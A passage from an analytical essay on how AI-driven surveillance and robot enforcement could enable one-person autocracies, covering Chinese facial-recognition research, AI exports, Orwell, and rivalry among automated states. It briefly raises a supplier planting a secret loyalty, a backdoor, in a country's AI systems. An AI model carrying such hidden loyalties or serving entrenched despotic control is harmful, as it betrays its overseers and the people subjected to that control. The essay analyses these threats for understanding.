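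The companies that won the contracts also became more innovative in products for both private customers and the government. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and technical progress could reinforce each other, because AI strengthens the regime and the regime's spending on control leads to better AI. This counts against Caplan's argument that closed regimes fall behind, at least for a technology that regimes want for surveillance.

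The study covers a period when facial recognition mostly helped human police find people, so it provides evidence that AI makes enforcers more effective but little evidence about whether AI can replace them. China was also far from one-person rule in the strict sense, because the government still needed officers to make arrests. Chinese news media are censored, so some of the decline in recorded unrest could be due to less reporting.

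A ruler elsewhere might not need to develop any of this. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same four economists, found that China was more likely than other countries to export facial recognition AI. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy it from China, particularly in years of unrest, but their purchases from the United States showed no such pattern. These are correlations, and a sale doesn't prove that the Chinese government wanted to keep the buyer in power. A company may sell to anyone who pays, and the ruler can use the technology whatever the seller's motive.

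Competition between suppliers would strengthen the ruler's position. If the United States refused to sell police robots to a dictator, China might sell them to gain an ally or a military base. American officials might then decide that refusing had achieved nothing. Both superpowers reasoned this way when they supported dictators during the Cold War.

A ruler who imports robot enforcers faces a version of the guardianship dilemma. Forethought warns that a foreign adversary could plant a secret loyalty in a country's AI systems, and a supplier would be especially well placed to do this. Even an honest supplier could withhold spare parts and software updates. A ruler whose robots would stop working if a foreign government withdrew its support still depends on people who can refuse, and so hasn't achieved one-person rule in the full sense. To achieve it, the ruler would need to be able to maintain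 and replace the robots at home, or have several competing suppliers and enough stock to get through a dispute with any of them.

### A world of several one-person states

In his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, George Orwell argued that expensive weapons such as tanks and bombers favour despotism, while cheap, simple ones such as rifles give ordinary people a chance. Since only a few countries could afford atomic bombs, he expected two or three "monstrous super-states" to divide the world. They would be unable to conquer one another and might tacitly agree to use the bomb only against people who couldn't retaliate. He thought their subjects would have even less hope of a successful revolt than before.

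Orwell was largely right that nuclear powers would avoid all-out war with one another, but he was too pessimistic about their subjects' ability to resist. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and still collapsed in 1991, after hard-liners attempted a coup and elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Nuclear weapons protected the country from invasion, but the government still needed people who would obey an order to clear a crowd from a street.

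Automated enforcement would give a ruler a means of controlling the population, which the atomic bomb did not. It is less clear whether it counts as a cheap or an expensive weapon in Orwell's sense, because anyone can download a good model and small drones cost little. But controlling a population takes data centres, factories and very large numbers of machines, which rebels would find hard to match. If several countries had loyal robot armies and could also deter invasion, each could remain under one-person rule indefinitely without any of them having a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI.

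Competition between such states might protect their subjects less than it did in the past. Rulers often had to treat people tolerably well because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and some of those people could leave for a better-run country. A ruler whose machines do the work gains nothing from a population's skill or health. That ruler would have less reason to stop people from leaving, but other rulers would also have less reason to let them in.

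Competition could even push a ruler to give the population less. Binder's doubling times for the economy are about 12 months if all output is reinvested and 20 months if half is consumed. At those rates, the economy of a ruler who gave the population almost nothing would grow to 32 times its original size in five years, while the economy of a ruler who let the population consume half of output would grow to only 8 times. If the two feared a war, the more generous ruler would be under pressure to cut consumption.

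That pressure might not last. Once an economy had grown 32-fold, half of its original output would be less than 2% of the new total. A ruler could then let everyone live as well as before while giving up very little military strength. Nothing would force the ruler to do so, so the subjects would depend on the ruler's goodwill, or perhaps on the ruler's wish to look better than the neighbours.

Rivals could also give a ruler more reason to repress. 80,000 Hours points out that autocrats jail and torture people partly to protect their own power, so a ruler whose position was guaranteed forever would have less need to, unless driven by spite or fanaticism. A ruler with hostile neighbours has no such guarantee. Any dissident might be working for a foreign state or helping it hack the ruler's robots, so surveillance and arrests would still serve a purpose.

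The main benefit of having several states would be that one that remained free might rescue another's subjects, which could not happen under a world ruler. But the rulers could agree to prevent such rescues. Forethought notes that foreign states could stop a coup leader who controlled only one country from making the regime permanent, but that they might instead sign treaties not to interfere in one another's affairs, and that these treaties could themselves become permanent.

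European monarchs tried a similar pact after the defeat of Napoleon. In 1849 the Russian tsar sent an army to help the Austrian emperor crush a revolution in Hungary. Five years later, Austria sided with Russia's enemies in the Crimean War, without joining the fighting. If AI systems could hold rulers to such a pact even after it stopped serving the rulers' interests, their subjects could no longer count on them to fall out with each other.
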